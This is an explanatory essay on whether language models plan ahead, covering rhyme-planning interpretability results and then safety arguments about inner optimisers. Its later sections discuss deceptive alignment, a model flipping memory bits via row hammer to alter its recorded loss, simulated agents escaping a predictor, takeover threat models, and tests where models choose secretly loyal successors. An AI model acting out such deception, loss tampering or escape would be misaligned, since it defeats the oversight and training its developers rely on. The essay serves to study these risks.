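In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, they trained a second network, with 30 million units called features, to imitate the model's MLPs. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound.

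The researchers worked backwards from "rabbit" and found that part of the calculation took place at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the line. They also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

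This evidence came from the imitation, so the researchers then changed the activations of Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing both candidates and inserting a feature for "green" from another poem made the model end the line with "green". This had an effect only at the line-break token.

In a random sample of 25 poems, researchers inserted "rabbit" or "green", and the model, Haiku, ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. The rest of the line usually changed to fit that word. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

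These experiments show that Haiku can write towards a word represented at the line break, but not how often it does so unaided. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the imitation missed some, or the model doesn't always plan. Their method gave them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and the paper presents the successes. One of its successful "rabbit" examples ends in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

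Haiku is also a production model trained on more than prediction, so studying it can't show whether prediction alone produces this behaviour. Outside researchers can't examine its weights, so they have turned to open models.

### Open and pretrained models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, including pretrained models and versions tuned to follow instructions. They averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. Adding 1.5 times this difference to the activations at a single token near the end of a new first line could change the rhyme of the line the model wrote next. For example, one of Google's Gemma models followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards "-ight", it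 wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To test whether the earlier words of the second line already pointed to the rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked each model to fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers changed a model's activations to steer it towards a new rhyme, the lines it wrote led to that rhyme about as reliably. The subject of the first line can't explain this, because the intervention changed only the activations, not the first line's words.

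The pretrained models also showed these effects, though generally more weakly, so training for prediction can teach a model to prepare for a rhyme. The effects don't show whether the model chooses the rhyme before starting the second line. Changing the activations at the last word of the first line is much like changing that word, and the model could still wait until the end of the second line to look back at it. Only Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B responded strongly to changes at the line break, where Haiku's candidates had appeared, and both did so even in their pretrained versions.

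Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, reached a similar result by activation patching. They patched one token at a time, in every layer, using activations from a first line with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of second lines that then took that rhyme:

| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
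| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma 3 27B's output depended much on that information. The percentages are rough because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts, with 20 samples each, but Gemma's 67 per cent is too far from the other models' figures to be an accident of sampling. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as Gemma.

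Most models therefore seem to retrieve the rhyme from the first line when they need it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, traced this process in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights. Near the end of the second line, features that detect the approaching line end cause attention heads to retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line. Changing the rhyme features in the first line made the larger models produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before it didn't make that rhyme any easier to reach.

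The same models did prepare for a word when it was only one or two tokens away. To complete the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant", a model must first write "an". The smallest models always chose "a", while the 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. When the models got such a sentence wrong, strengthening the "accountant" features made "an" much more likely.

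Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal, but Hanna and Ameisen think planning several tokens ahead is rare even in their largest model. The tests they used may partly explain the disagreement. A model could write most of a line without planning its ending, prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words, as when it writes "golden" to lead into "light", and still do well on Maar and colleagues' test of the missing word. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that two attention heads carry the rhyme forward and usually affect the output only towards the end of the line. There is good evidence of this short-range preparation in many models, but only a few appear to choose an ending at the line break.

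### Preparing for later tokens

Knowing that a line will end in "rabbit" does little to help a model predict the line's first word, "His". In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) use the term "pre-caching" for when a model computes something for later use that doesn't help with the next token. They use "breadcrumbs" for the alternative, in which the model computes only what helps with the next token and some of it happens to be useful at later positions.

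To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they trained some models "myopically", blocking what Rofin and colleagues later called the pre-cached part of the gradient. A myopic model can use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching.

They first used an artificial task. The model reads a series of random numbers, and at each position it has to output either the current number or

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})$$

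where $x_{n-i}$ is the number $i$ places back. The sine of a number is useless when the number arrives, but calculating it then leaves only an addition for later. With the sum required 30 per cent of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer had an error of 0.003. The myopic version had an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 for always answering zero. Probes confirmed that the ordinary model was calculating the sines in advance.

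On real text, the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. On average, the myopic model gave the true next token about 11 per cent less probability. A model that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs provided most of the benefit of context.

Rofin and colleagues found a much larger penalty, 0.76, in their experiment on children's stories, but they used different models and text, so it is unclear why the results differ so much. Wu and colleagues also found that the penalty grew with model size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Those models started from ordinary pretrained weights, so some of the growth may reflect the difficulty of retraining larger models.

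How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models carried information mainly about the next few tokens on an artificial grammar, but about much later tokens on long path-finding problems. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did, but they did far better on rhymes about the same distance away.

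Training for prediction can reward a model for guessing a rhyme early because human poets plan their rhymes. A poet who wants to end on "rabbit" may write "like a starving" to get there, so a model that has guessed the ending will predict those words better. During pretraining, the "rabbit" feature forecasts the word the poet will end on. When the model generates its own poem, the same feature becomes a plan, because the model now writes the words that lead to "rabbit".

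The incentive to prepare for later words may be weak, however. Hanna and Ameisen point out that if a model fails to prepare for "accountant", the training text supplies the correct "an" anyway. The mistake increases the loss at that position, but the model doesn't have to continue from it.

### Do the candidate words amount to a search?

The way Haiku chooses a rhyme meets part of the standard for search. The model represents two candidate words, and suppressing the stronger one makes it choose the other. But every language model scores thousands of candidate tokens at its output and gives the highest-scoring one the most probability. If that were enough, every language model would count as an optimiser. Haiku's rhyming is more interesting because the model represents the candidates several words before it reaches the rhyme, and shapes the line around one of them.

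However, nobody has shown that Haiku works out a line ending in "rabbit" and another ending in "habit", then compares them. The sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot could activate "rabbit" more strongly than "habit" without any such comparison. In Leela, by contrast, changing a later move could alter the choice between two first moves, so the candidates' scores depended on what would follow from them. Haiku's choice of rhyme is at most a very small search, and the evidence for search is weaker than in Leela.

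The models seem to choose a word by how well it fits the sound and sense of the first line. In a pretrained model, training favours this criterion only because it helps to predict what people write. In Haiku, later training may have added a preference for lines that people like. When researchers insert "green", the model usually writes towards it even though it doesn't rhyme, so whatever applies the criterion doesn't reliably reject a bad candidate once it is in place. The insertion may have been too strong for the model to override, but there is no sign that the rest of the line serves a persistent aim. None of these experiments suggests that the models choose words for their effect on a reader.

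### Words the model could say

At the line break, "rabbit" is a word that Haiku is ready to say but has not yet said. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a general method for finding such words, which they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer changes the final layer, both at the same position and at later ones:

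$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and the average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the output layer gives a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging picks out a general tendency to say a word rather than an effect specific to one prompt.

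When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and "introspect deeply", it just counted. But the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which tracked its progress, and words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". These words appeared mainly in the middle layers, and the next token replaced them in the last few layers.

Only a few such words are strongly active at a time, and most of the model's internal features lie outside this set. When the researchers suppressed this set, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles if interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and removing the newly trained representations largely reversed the improvement. The representations a model uses to talk about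 something also seem to guide what it does.

Gurnee and colleagues compare this small set to the global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a little of its activity available for speech and deliberate thought. The most useful finding for the argument from narrow outputs is that the model selects a small amount of reportable content well before the output layer. The size of a token can't fully explain this selection, since many of the selected words never appear in the output. The researchers suggest a different advantage, that many parts of the network can use a result stored in a common format.

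Translating this content into words also seems easy, because the lens produces a readable list using one fixed linear map per layer. That counts against Ruthenis's idea that the translation needs a powerful search, but only for this content. The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and a linear map would miss anything that needed a more elaborate translation. The lens also doesn't show how the network selects what enters the set. The researchers saw some competition between representations, which might be a search or might just be stronger signals displacing weaker ones.

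### Written reasoning

All the preparation described so far has to happen within the model's fixed number of layers. Suppose a calculation takes 500 steps, each step depends on the one before, and a layer can perform one step. A model with 96 layers can't finish it in one pass. But if it writes down its intermediate result after each pass and reads it back, it can finish in six passes, ignoring the layers needed for reading and writing.

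When a model reasons in writing, each new token gives it another pass through all its layers, and the tokens already written serve as memory. Intermediate results have to fit into words, so a single number is easy to pass on, but a large set of chess positions would take many tokens. Within those limits, the model can search in the full sense by writing down a candidate, testing it, rejecting it and trying another, even if no single pass through the network contains a search.

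However, the text may not record all of the search. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which models nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. Such a model seems to settle on the answer first and write towards it, as Haiku does with a rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one, but its features had computed the approximate sum and the last digit separately.

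A pretrained model can write out reasoning because people do so in its training text. Companies now also train models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own text and receives a score for the result, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then increases the average score

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,R(y)$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y$ is a complete piece of text the model might write, and $R(y)$ is its score. There is no longer any existing text to match. If people solve a certain kind of problem correctly 30 per cent of the time, a pure predictor does best by giving correct solutions a probability of 0.3. A model rewarded for correct answers does best by giving them a probability of 1.

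This also means the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which Hanna and Ameisen suggest may put it under more pressure to plan. If such a model searches through candidate solutions in its written reasoning, both the search and the criterion it uses to choose among them may result as much from training on reward as from training for prediction.

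## Whether an optimiser inside a predictor would act on the outside world

A model that searches for a good prediction has to use its limited computation well. It might choose which earlier sentences to consider, or which of two explanations to work out further. In 2008, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that such choices could be dangerous. As Cohen and Hutter restate his argument, the part of the model that makes these choices has the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity's resources. On this argument, if that part were capable enough, it would try to take control of those resources.

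An inner optimiser wouldn't necessarily act on the outside world. A chess program has a goal and decides how to use its computing time, but it doesn't try to get a faster computer, because its options are chess moves and it models only the board. An inner optimiser would act on the outside world only if it represented that world as something its calculations could affect, and had a reason to affect it.

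### Predicting well as a means to something else

Deceptive alignment, which Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019, would supply both. A deceptively aligned model has an aim of its own but behaves well during training, because it understands that training would otherwise change its weights. Once it judges that training is over, it pursues its aim.

Hubinger and colleagues used agents that learn by reward as their examples, but the idea can be adapted to a predictor. Suppose a language model aims to have as many copies of itself running as possible. It would have to believe that it is a program on a computer on Earth, that bad predictions in training would change its weights, and that its output will later affect people. It would then predict each word as well as it could until training ended, and its loss would match that of a plain predictor with the same knowledge.

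Almost any aim would give the model this reason to predict well, so a deceptive model's aim needn't resemble accurate prediction. By contrast, the agent that learned to go to red objects had an objective that matched the intended one in every training maze. But equal loss shows only that a deceptive model could survive training if it appeared, not that training would produce one.

### Forecasts that affect their own outcomes

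Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, calls a guess about something that has already happened a postdiction. GPT-3 learned by postdiction, because somebody had already written each word it had to guess, so training couldn't reward the model for influencing that word.

Forecasts can influence what happens. Byrnes cites *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski about a prediction machine that could learn to make self-fulfilling prophecies. *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies* defines these as prophecies that make themselves more likely by affecting their environment.

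For example, suppose a predictor publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will fail. If $p$ is at most one half, customers stay calm and the bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing. If $p$ is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 99 per cent. Writing $q(p)$ for the chance of failure after the forecast, the average loss is

$$L(p) = -q(p)\ln p - (1-q(p))\ln(1-p)$$

A forecast of 0.1 has a loss of 0.33, while a forecast of 0.99 has a loss of 0.06. Each forecast matches the true chance of failure once the predictor has published it, but the panic makes the outcome easier to predict.

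Whether training leads to the panic depends on the method. If engineers try many predictors and keep the one with the lowest loss, they will end up with the one that forecasts 0.99. Gradient descent treats each outcome as given. If the forecast starts at 0.3, a tenth of the banks fail and the forecast moves down towards 0.1. If it starts at 0.7, nearly all of them fail and it moves up towards 0.99. Gradient descent can therefore settle on a self-fulfilling forecast, but in this example it does not tend to move from the calm forecast to the panic.

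A model can also influence the outside world if people act on its expectations while it is still learning. Byrnes imagines people who watch a model's internal expectations about share prices, buying when it expects a rise and doing nothing when it expects a fall. Their buying pushes the price up, so the model's expectations of a rise come true more often, and it gradually stops expecting falls. Byrnes suggests three precautions: leaving the expectations alone until learning has finished, keeping any resulting decisions out of the model's data, or telling the model what people have read, so it can learn that the price rose because they acted on its expectation.

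An optimiser inside a predictor doesn't need an aim concerning the outside world. The conclusion that pretraining doesn't reward manipulation depends on the answers being fixed before the model guesses, which is true of old text but not of live forecasts. The conclusion also covers only what training rewards, so such an aim could still arise for some other reason.

### What backpropagation leaves out

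A model might also lower its recorded loss by interfering with the computer. In a fault called row hammer, a program reads one row of memory so often that bits in a neighbouring row flip. With certain weights, just running the model might flip bits in the stored loss, so that the computer records 0 instead of 2.

Engineers calculate the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the rules of calculus to every operation in the intended program. The memory fault isn't one of those operations, so the gradient contains no term for it:

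$$\text{weight change} \propto -\nabla L_{\text{intended}}, \quad \text{not} \quad -\nabla L_{\text{recorded}}$$

The alternative is to change each weight slightly, run the whole model again and compare the recorded losses. With a million weights, this takes 1,000,001 runs per gradient, so it is far too slow for large networks. But the benefit of the fault would show up in the recorded losses, so this method would push the weights towards exploiting it, as would simple trial and error. With backpropagation, Byrnes expects that a model which happened to exploit the fault would be as likely to lose that behaviour as to keep it.

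The protection is incomplete, because the fault could corrupt the gradient as well as the loss. Byrnes thinks this is unlikely to strengthen the fault consistently. The protection is also weaker in reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to high reward, regardless of how they do so. A language model therefore loses some of this protection when companies train it further on reward.

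### Processing that stays inside the algorithm

Byrnes expects predictors to contain inner optimisers, but doesn't think this alone makes them dangerous. He thinks the important question is whether any step in the model's processing happens because of its anticipated effects outside the algorithm. Every step has some outside effects, such as warming the chip, but those effects usually don't explain why the step happens. If they do, he calls the processing "4th-wall-breaking". Otherwise it is "within-universe" processing, and would happen for the same reasons if the program ran in encrypted form in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean.

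A physical robot that learns from reward optimises its effects on the outside world, because it repeats movements that had good effects. A predictor that tries several ways of analysing a sentence and picks the one that seems most accurate is an inner optimiser, but its optimisation stays inside the algorithm. Its criterion may work poorly on unfamiliar text, but this would lead to a bad prediction, which Byrnes regards as a problem of capability rather than safety. Even a model that learns to predict its own activations can keep its optimisation inside the algorithm, as long as it doesn't choose those activations to make the next prediction easier.

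Byrnes is fairly confident that a model whose processing stays inside the algorithm is safe, but he has only a "low-confidence hunch" that training for prediction produces one. The hunch rests on the premise that a slight tendency to consider outside effects doesn't improve predictions, so gradient descent doesn't strengthen it.

In the comments, Hubinger objected to this hunch. He expects deception mainly because a deceptive model may be a simple solution, and he thinks training could find it without rewarding each step towards it. Byrnes found that plausible for a robot, which needs to plan in the real world to do its job. The simplest successful robot might apply its planning to some very simple goal and do its job as a means to that goal. A predictor of recorded data doesn't need to plan in the real world, so Byrnes expects a model without that ability to be simpler. Hubinger thinks the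 ability comes naturally with others that a good predictor needs, such as modelling the world and searching over strategies. The disagreement depends largely on how much complexity real-world planning adds to a model that can already do both.

### An optimiser that models only its own computation

Cohen and Hutter, whose paper appeared in *AI Magazine* in November 2025, give a reason to think the extra complexity is considerable. An inner optimiser's actions are choices about what to compute next, and to choose well it needs a model of their effects. In what they call Model N, these choices affect only the rest of the current computation, and nothing after the prediction matters. In Model M, the choices also affect the computer as a physical object, and through it the Earth.

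Under either model, the optimiser can know a great deal about the Earth, as it must to predict people. The models differ on whether its actions affect the Earth. Both fit its experience equally well, because its choices have never had a visible effect outside the computation before the computation ended. Engineers take great care to build computers that prevent such effects. The optimiser should therefore adopt the simpler Model N, and would have no reason to look for a fault such as row hammer until it had exploited one by accident.

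Cohen and Hutter consider the objection that Model M adds nothing, because the optimiser already has a detailed picture of the Earth, including the computer it runs on. They reply that the optimiser has to compare actions it might take, while a description of the Earth includes only the actions it does take. To evaluate another action, Model M has to alter the state of one particular computer and work out what follows. The laws of physics don't specify which part of the world to alter, so Model M needs extra rules to connect the action to the world.

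This seems right, but the connection might not take long to describe. Picking out one computer from a billion takes about 30 bits. Under Solomonoff induction, that would reduce Model M's weight by a factor of a billion, and the optimiser's past actions would provide no evidence to offset this. But an optimiser in a language model could learn from text that explains how companies train such models and how memory faults occur. If it inferred that it was inside such a model, it would have a reason to take Model M seriously before it had affected anything outside. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion therefore depends on this indirect evidence having little influence on how the optimiser models its own actions.

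The argument also assumes that the optimiser's goal is accurate prediction, so it doesn't directly address deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter respond to that by questioning whether an optimiser would have the beliefs that deception requires. To predict well, it only has to model the effects of its possible actions, as current planning algorithms apparently do without representing themselves. It doesn't have to believe that its environment will still exist after the next weight update, or identify itself with a particular program or computer.

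### Could a deceptive model survive training?

Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a deceptive predictor could protect its aim. Such a model needs one part that predicts what a person would write and another that decides whether to output that prediction. During training, the deciding part always chooses to output it. A mechanism that did so automatically would work just as well, which resembles Christiano's point about the smallest circuit. Cohen and Hutter expect training to replace the deciding part, or reuse its weights for something that improves predictions. Even a superintelligent decider couldn't prevent this, since it has only one acceptable choice and can't use it to steer the changes to a huge number of weights.

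However, backpropagation doesn't automatically remove a useless part. If small changes to the decider's weights never change its "yes", the gradient of the loss for those weights is zero, so it doesn't change them. They would change only for some other reason, such as a penalty on large weights or competition from calculations that could use the same weights. Cohen and Hutter illustrate this competition with the analogy of a network that learns to identify both pictures and music, then trains only on pictures and gradually loses its ability to identify music.

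They accept that this isn't conclusive, especially in networks that share weights between parts. In a transformer, for example, the weights that help a deceptive model plan might also help it predict people who plan, in which case training for prediction would preserve at least some of them. The conclusion that deception would disappear depends on the decider using weights that accurate prediction doesn't require.

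### Imitating people who plan

David Krueger argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) that a good imitator of human decisions should recover something like the planning behind them. In Cohen and Hutter's version of his argument, the model might then learn to achieve a goal as well as possible, rather than as a person would, because that is simpler to describe. The best way to achieve the goal might involve taking over the world.

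Cohen and Hutter reply that the data easily distinguish acting like a person from acting like a perfect planner. Even someone who spends hours on the wording of a paper doesn't first seize control of humanity to make sure the paper is good. A model could act like a person in most situations and like a perfect planner in a few, but it would be more complicated than one that acts like a person throughout.

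They also answer Yudkowsky's later argument that a model able to simulate a person's planning must be able to plan. They agree that the model could plan, but a planning routine needs a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of what those actions do. When the model predicts how somebody would order computer parts, the routine may produce a list of emails to send, but producing the list doesn't send them. To act on the world directly, the routine would have to choose among values to write into the computer's memory, and imitating a person doesn't require the model to give it those options.

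A simulated agent, if detailed enough, might itself look for ways to act on the outside world. Byrnes imagines a model that simulates him closely, including his tendency to wonder whether he is in a simulation and look for a way out. The simulated Byrnes might then find a memory fault and take control of the predictor. Byrnes thinks the logic is "pretty sound", but hopes that a larger AI system containing the predictor could learn to avoid running such simulations. The threat depends on the predictor simulating him in enough detail to carry out his search for an exit, rather than only predicting what he would write about one.

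Cohen and Hutter also argue more generally that a model that gained complete control over humanity and let it die out would be an obviously bad imitation of a human. No human has ever gained such control, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. This argument is convincing for situations like those in the training data, but there is no record of how people would use power that nobody has ever had.

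The argument also covers only imitators. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the most advanced language models are agents that companies have trained on reward, with a penalty for departing too far from a purely predictive model. The paper finds that this penalty doesn't reliably control an agent when the predictive model is Bayesian, meaning that it weighs hypotheses by the evidence, so an agent may be unsafe even if the predictor is safe.

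### Is a plain predictor simpler?

Byrnes and Cohen both rely on the idea that a model needs extra complexity to plan for effects in the outside world. Abram Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, points out that nobody knows how to show that a harmful inner optimiser must be more complex than a model that simply predicts. If someone could show this, he says, developers could choose the simplest model that fits the data and there would be no inner alignment problem. He explicitly applies this point to models such as GPT that are trained only to predict.

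A plain predictor of people may already have to represent goals and planning, as Hubinger and colleagues argued, and a deceptive model could reuse those representations. The same is true of knowledge about training if the text describes it. This weakens the argument that a plain predictor needs only a world model, while a deceptive one also needs a goal and a way to plan. Demski also suggests that a short piece of added code might turn any predictor into a treacherous version of itself.

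A penalty on running time might not help. Under Levin complexity, a standard measure, doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as one extra bit of length. A person uses roughly the same amount of brain processing for each word, so a penalty that allows long documents also allows human-like intelligence. A program could also spread a harmful calculation over many outputs. A calculation of a trillion steps, spread over a year at one prediction per second, adds only about 32,000 steps to each prediction. This would require memory that lasts from one prediction to the next, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have between separate texts.

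Another approach is to run many models and accept only predictions on which they agree. Cohen proposed a version of this in 2021. If one of 100 models is always accurate and harmless, the others can't make the system output anything that this model rejects. Demski replied that no realistic model is always accurate, and that a harmful one could still disagree with the others. The system would then ask a person for help, so the harmful model could influence the outside world by timing its disagreements. For example, it could make a self-driving car ask for help just when the car needed to swerve.

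Demski argues that any rich enough set of models includes some harmful optimisers with a very low loss, so there is no guarantee that training will avoid them. His objection doesn't establish how likely training is to find one, and the chance might be one in ten or too small to matter. The objection also doesn't directly refute Cohen and Hutter, who ask how an optimiser would model its own actions rather than whether the simplest predictor contains an optimiser. But their conclusion also requires the extra rules in Model M to add substantial complexity to the network, and nobody has established how much they add.

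### Counting goals

Some people try to estimate the chance by counting. *counting arguments in ai safety* describes the general argument that if there are many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Here the Xs are models that predict well in pursuit of some other goal, and the Ys are models that simply do their task. The Xs could have a vast range of goals, far more than the Ys could.

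Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They compare it to an argument that neural networks will fail on new data. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to answer 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, and only one is completely right. If every set of answers were equally likely, we would expect a network to get about half the questions right, however well it had learned its training examples. But trained networks often do far better. Training favours some solutions over others, so counting the possible solutions does little to help us predict which one it will produce.

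One reply is that networks generalise well partly because researchers spent years finding methods that make them do so, and nobody has comparable methods for preventing deception. Researchers can also detect a network that has only memorised its data by testing it on new examples, but a deceptive model would answer those correctly. These are good reasons not to assume that training will prevent deception by itself, but they don't justify assuming that every goal is equally likely.

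Counting is weak even if we give simpler models more weight. Suppose that every deceptive model consists of the plain predictor, $c$ bits of machinery for deceptive planning, and a goal $g$ that takes $|g|$ bits to describe. If we weight programs as Solomonoff induction does, and no goal's description is the beginning of another's, the combined weight of the deceptive models relative to the plain predictor is

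$$\sum_g 2^{-(c+|g|)} = 2^{-c}\sum_g 2^{-|g|} \le 2^{-c}$$

The sum over goals can't exceed one, however many goals there are, because each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible goals but halves the weight of each. If the planning machinery takes 20 bits, all the deceptive models together have less than a millionth of the plain predictor's weight. If it takes none, they could have as much weight as the predictor. So even after counting goals, the result depends on how many bits the planning machinery takes, which Hubinger and Byrnes disagree about. The formula also assumes that a deceptive model contains a complete plain predictor. Demski points out that nobody has shown it must, and a deceptive model built another way might be shorter.

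### Faults in the objective and the data

John Wentworth replied to Demski that most of these failures have less to do with inner optimisers than they seem to. He imagines Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate anyone using a model to predict his behaviour. If the model predicts him correctly, he can influence its users by choosing what he will do, and if it doesn't, the prediction is useless. Wentworth thinks the real difficulty is that we haven't decided what we want the model to do in this situation, even if the model appears to contain a harmful agent.

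The bank forecast is similar. The predictor that causes a panic has the lower loss, so a perfect search for low loss would choose it. If we don't want the panic, the loss is the wrong objective. Wentworth treats the training data as part of the objective, because changing the data can have the same effect as changing the loss. For example, an image classifier learns the same wrong answers whether "true" and "false" are swapped in the formula for the loss or in the labels on the images. He thinks that once the objective and data are right, the only inner alignment problem left is a harmful process that exploits flaws in the search for a good model.

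By that standard, a deceptive predictor could also reflect a fault in the data. It has the lowest possible loss on the training text, but would have a higher loss than a plain predictor on data that included situations where it stops predicting honestly. Developers may be unable to supply that data, because the model might wait for something that happens only after training.

Demski answered that a problem can be a fault in both the objective and the inner optimiser. He and Wentworth agree that somebody has to solve these problems whatever they are called, but Demski doubts that it is enough to treat them as ordinary mistakes in the objective. Developers usually improve a predictor by reducing its average error, and a single well-timed deception, like the one in Christiano's argument about the ideal predictor, would hardly change that average.

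## Goals and characters in language models trained only to predict

A pretrained language model can write a convincing plan to seize power without having that goal itself. Finding out whether the model has any goal of its own is harder. Several groups published experiments in 2026 on what makes language models behave well or badly, but most of their results concern the characters a model predicts rather than the model itself.

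### The simulator account

The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, describes models such as GPT-3 as simulators of whatever produced their training text. People with aims wrote most of that text, so a good predictor has to continue it as such people would. On this account, the aims belong to the simulated people and the model doesn't favour any of them, so it will write the hero's death if the story is heading that way.

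We can express this as a sum over the characters or authors, $c$, who might be behind a prompt:

$$P(\text{text}\mid\text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(c\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{text}\mid c,\text{prompt})$$

This formula holds for any probabilities, so it doesn't show that a model represents characters internally. The simulator account makes the further claim that we can predict a model's behaviour by asking which characters its prompt and training make likely.

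A simulator also produces what is likely, not what would work best. Given a story in which an office needs a lot of paperclips, the model will probably write that somebody goes to a shop.

### Asking a predictor for useful work

In 2023, Evan Hubinger and others proposed using models trained only to predict by conditioning them, which means writing a prompt that makes the desired text likely. For example, the prompt might look like the first page of an excellent future paper on AI safety. A model that only predicts would continue the paper without needing plans of its own.

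The risk is that the model will predict that an AI wrote the paper. Suppose that people write 99 per cent of papers on the subject and AIs write the rest, but only one human paper in 10,000 is as good as the prompt implies, compared with one AI paper in ten. Then AIs wrote 91 per cent of the papers that are good enough. If some of those AIs are misaligned, an accurate predictor will sometimes write what a misaligned AI would write, including anything meant to mislead the reader, and asking for better work makes this more likely.

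This danger can arise even without an inner optimiser that has an aim other than prediction. The model could be doing exactly what training rewards while predicting an AI that has a harmful aim.

### Is there an aim behind the characters?

Adam Scherlis, whose post prompted Ruthenis's comment about narrow outputs, replied that the simulator account does not solve the predictor's own inner alignment. He distinguished failures of the character from failures of the simulator. A prompt for an honest expert might produce a liar who answers well to gain people's trust, which would be a failure of the character even though the simulator was working correctly. The simulator itself would fail if training had produced a deceptively aligned predictor. Such a model would play heroes and villains as convincingly as a plain predictor does, so skill at playing characters is no evidence against a hidden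 aim.

The forum essay *No, really, it predicts next tokens* takes the opposite view, that characters can have goals but the model only predicts. It describes a model that will be shut off forever unless its next word is "no". If the character it is writing would sing a line from a pop song instead, the model outputs that line and is shut off. In the comments, the author added that a goal can affect behaviour only by changing the tokens. A goal outside the character would have to make the output differ from what the character would say, and training has pushed strongly against such differences.

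That argument doesn't rule out a deceptively aligned model, whose output would differ from the character's only after training. The author doubts that training would produce one, except in systems that learn by interacting with the world.

A commenter replied that some tasks, such as finding the best move in a chess position, are too hard to do without an inner optimiser. The commenter argued that because the loss depends only on predictions, it would place almost no constraint on such an optimiser's goals, and compared this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but gave them many other desires. The author answered that any thinking about the chess move belongs to the character, and suspected that they disagreed about what counts as a character.

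Part of the disagreement is substantive. The look-ahead in Leela's network supports the commenter's claim that hard predictions can lead to search, but it doesn't support the second step, from search to arbitrary desires. A researcher could test that step by changing the character while keeping the model the same, and checking whether the aim persists.

### Changing what the training text says about AI

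If models learn characters from text, stories about AI should affect how they predict an AI will act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four language models with 6.9 billion weights. Each was trained on about 550 billion tokens. One model's text was ordinary, and another's had most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus artificial news articles, research papers, film plots and other documents in which AIs faced dilemmas. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. These documents made up about 1 per cent of each model's text.

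The researchers then tested the pretrained models, before any assistant training. A prompt told the model that it was an AI assistant and offered it two actions. In one dilemma, for example, it could make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. These are the shares of misaligned choices:

| Training text | Questions matched to the added documents | Questions based on a textbook |
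|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

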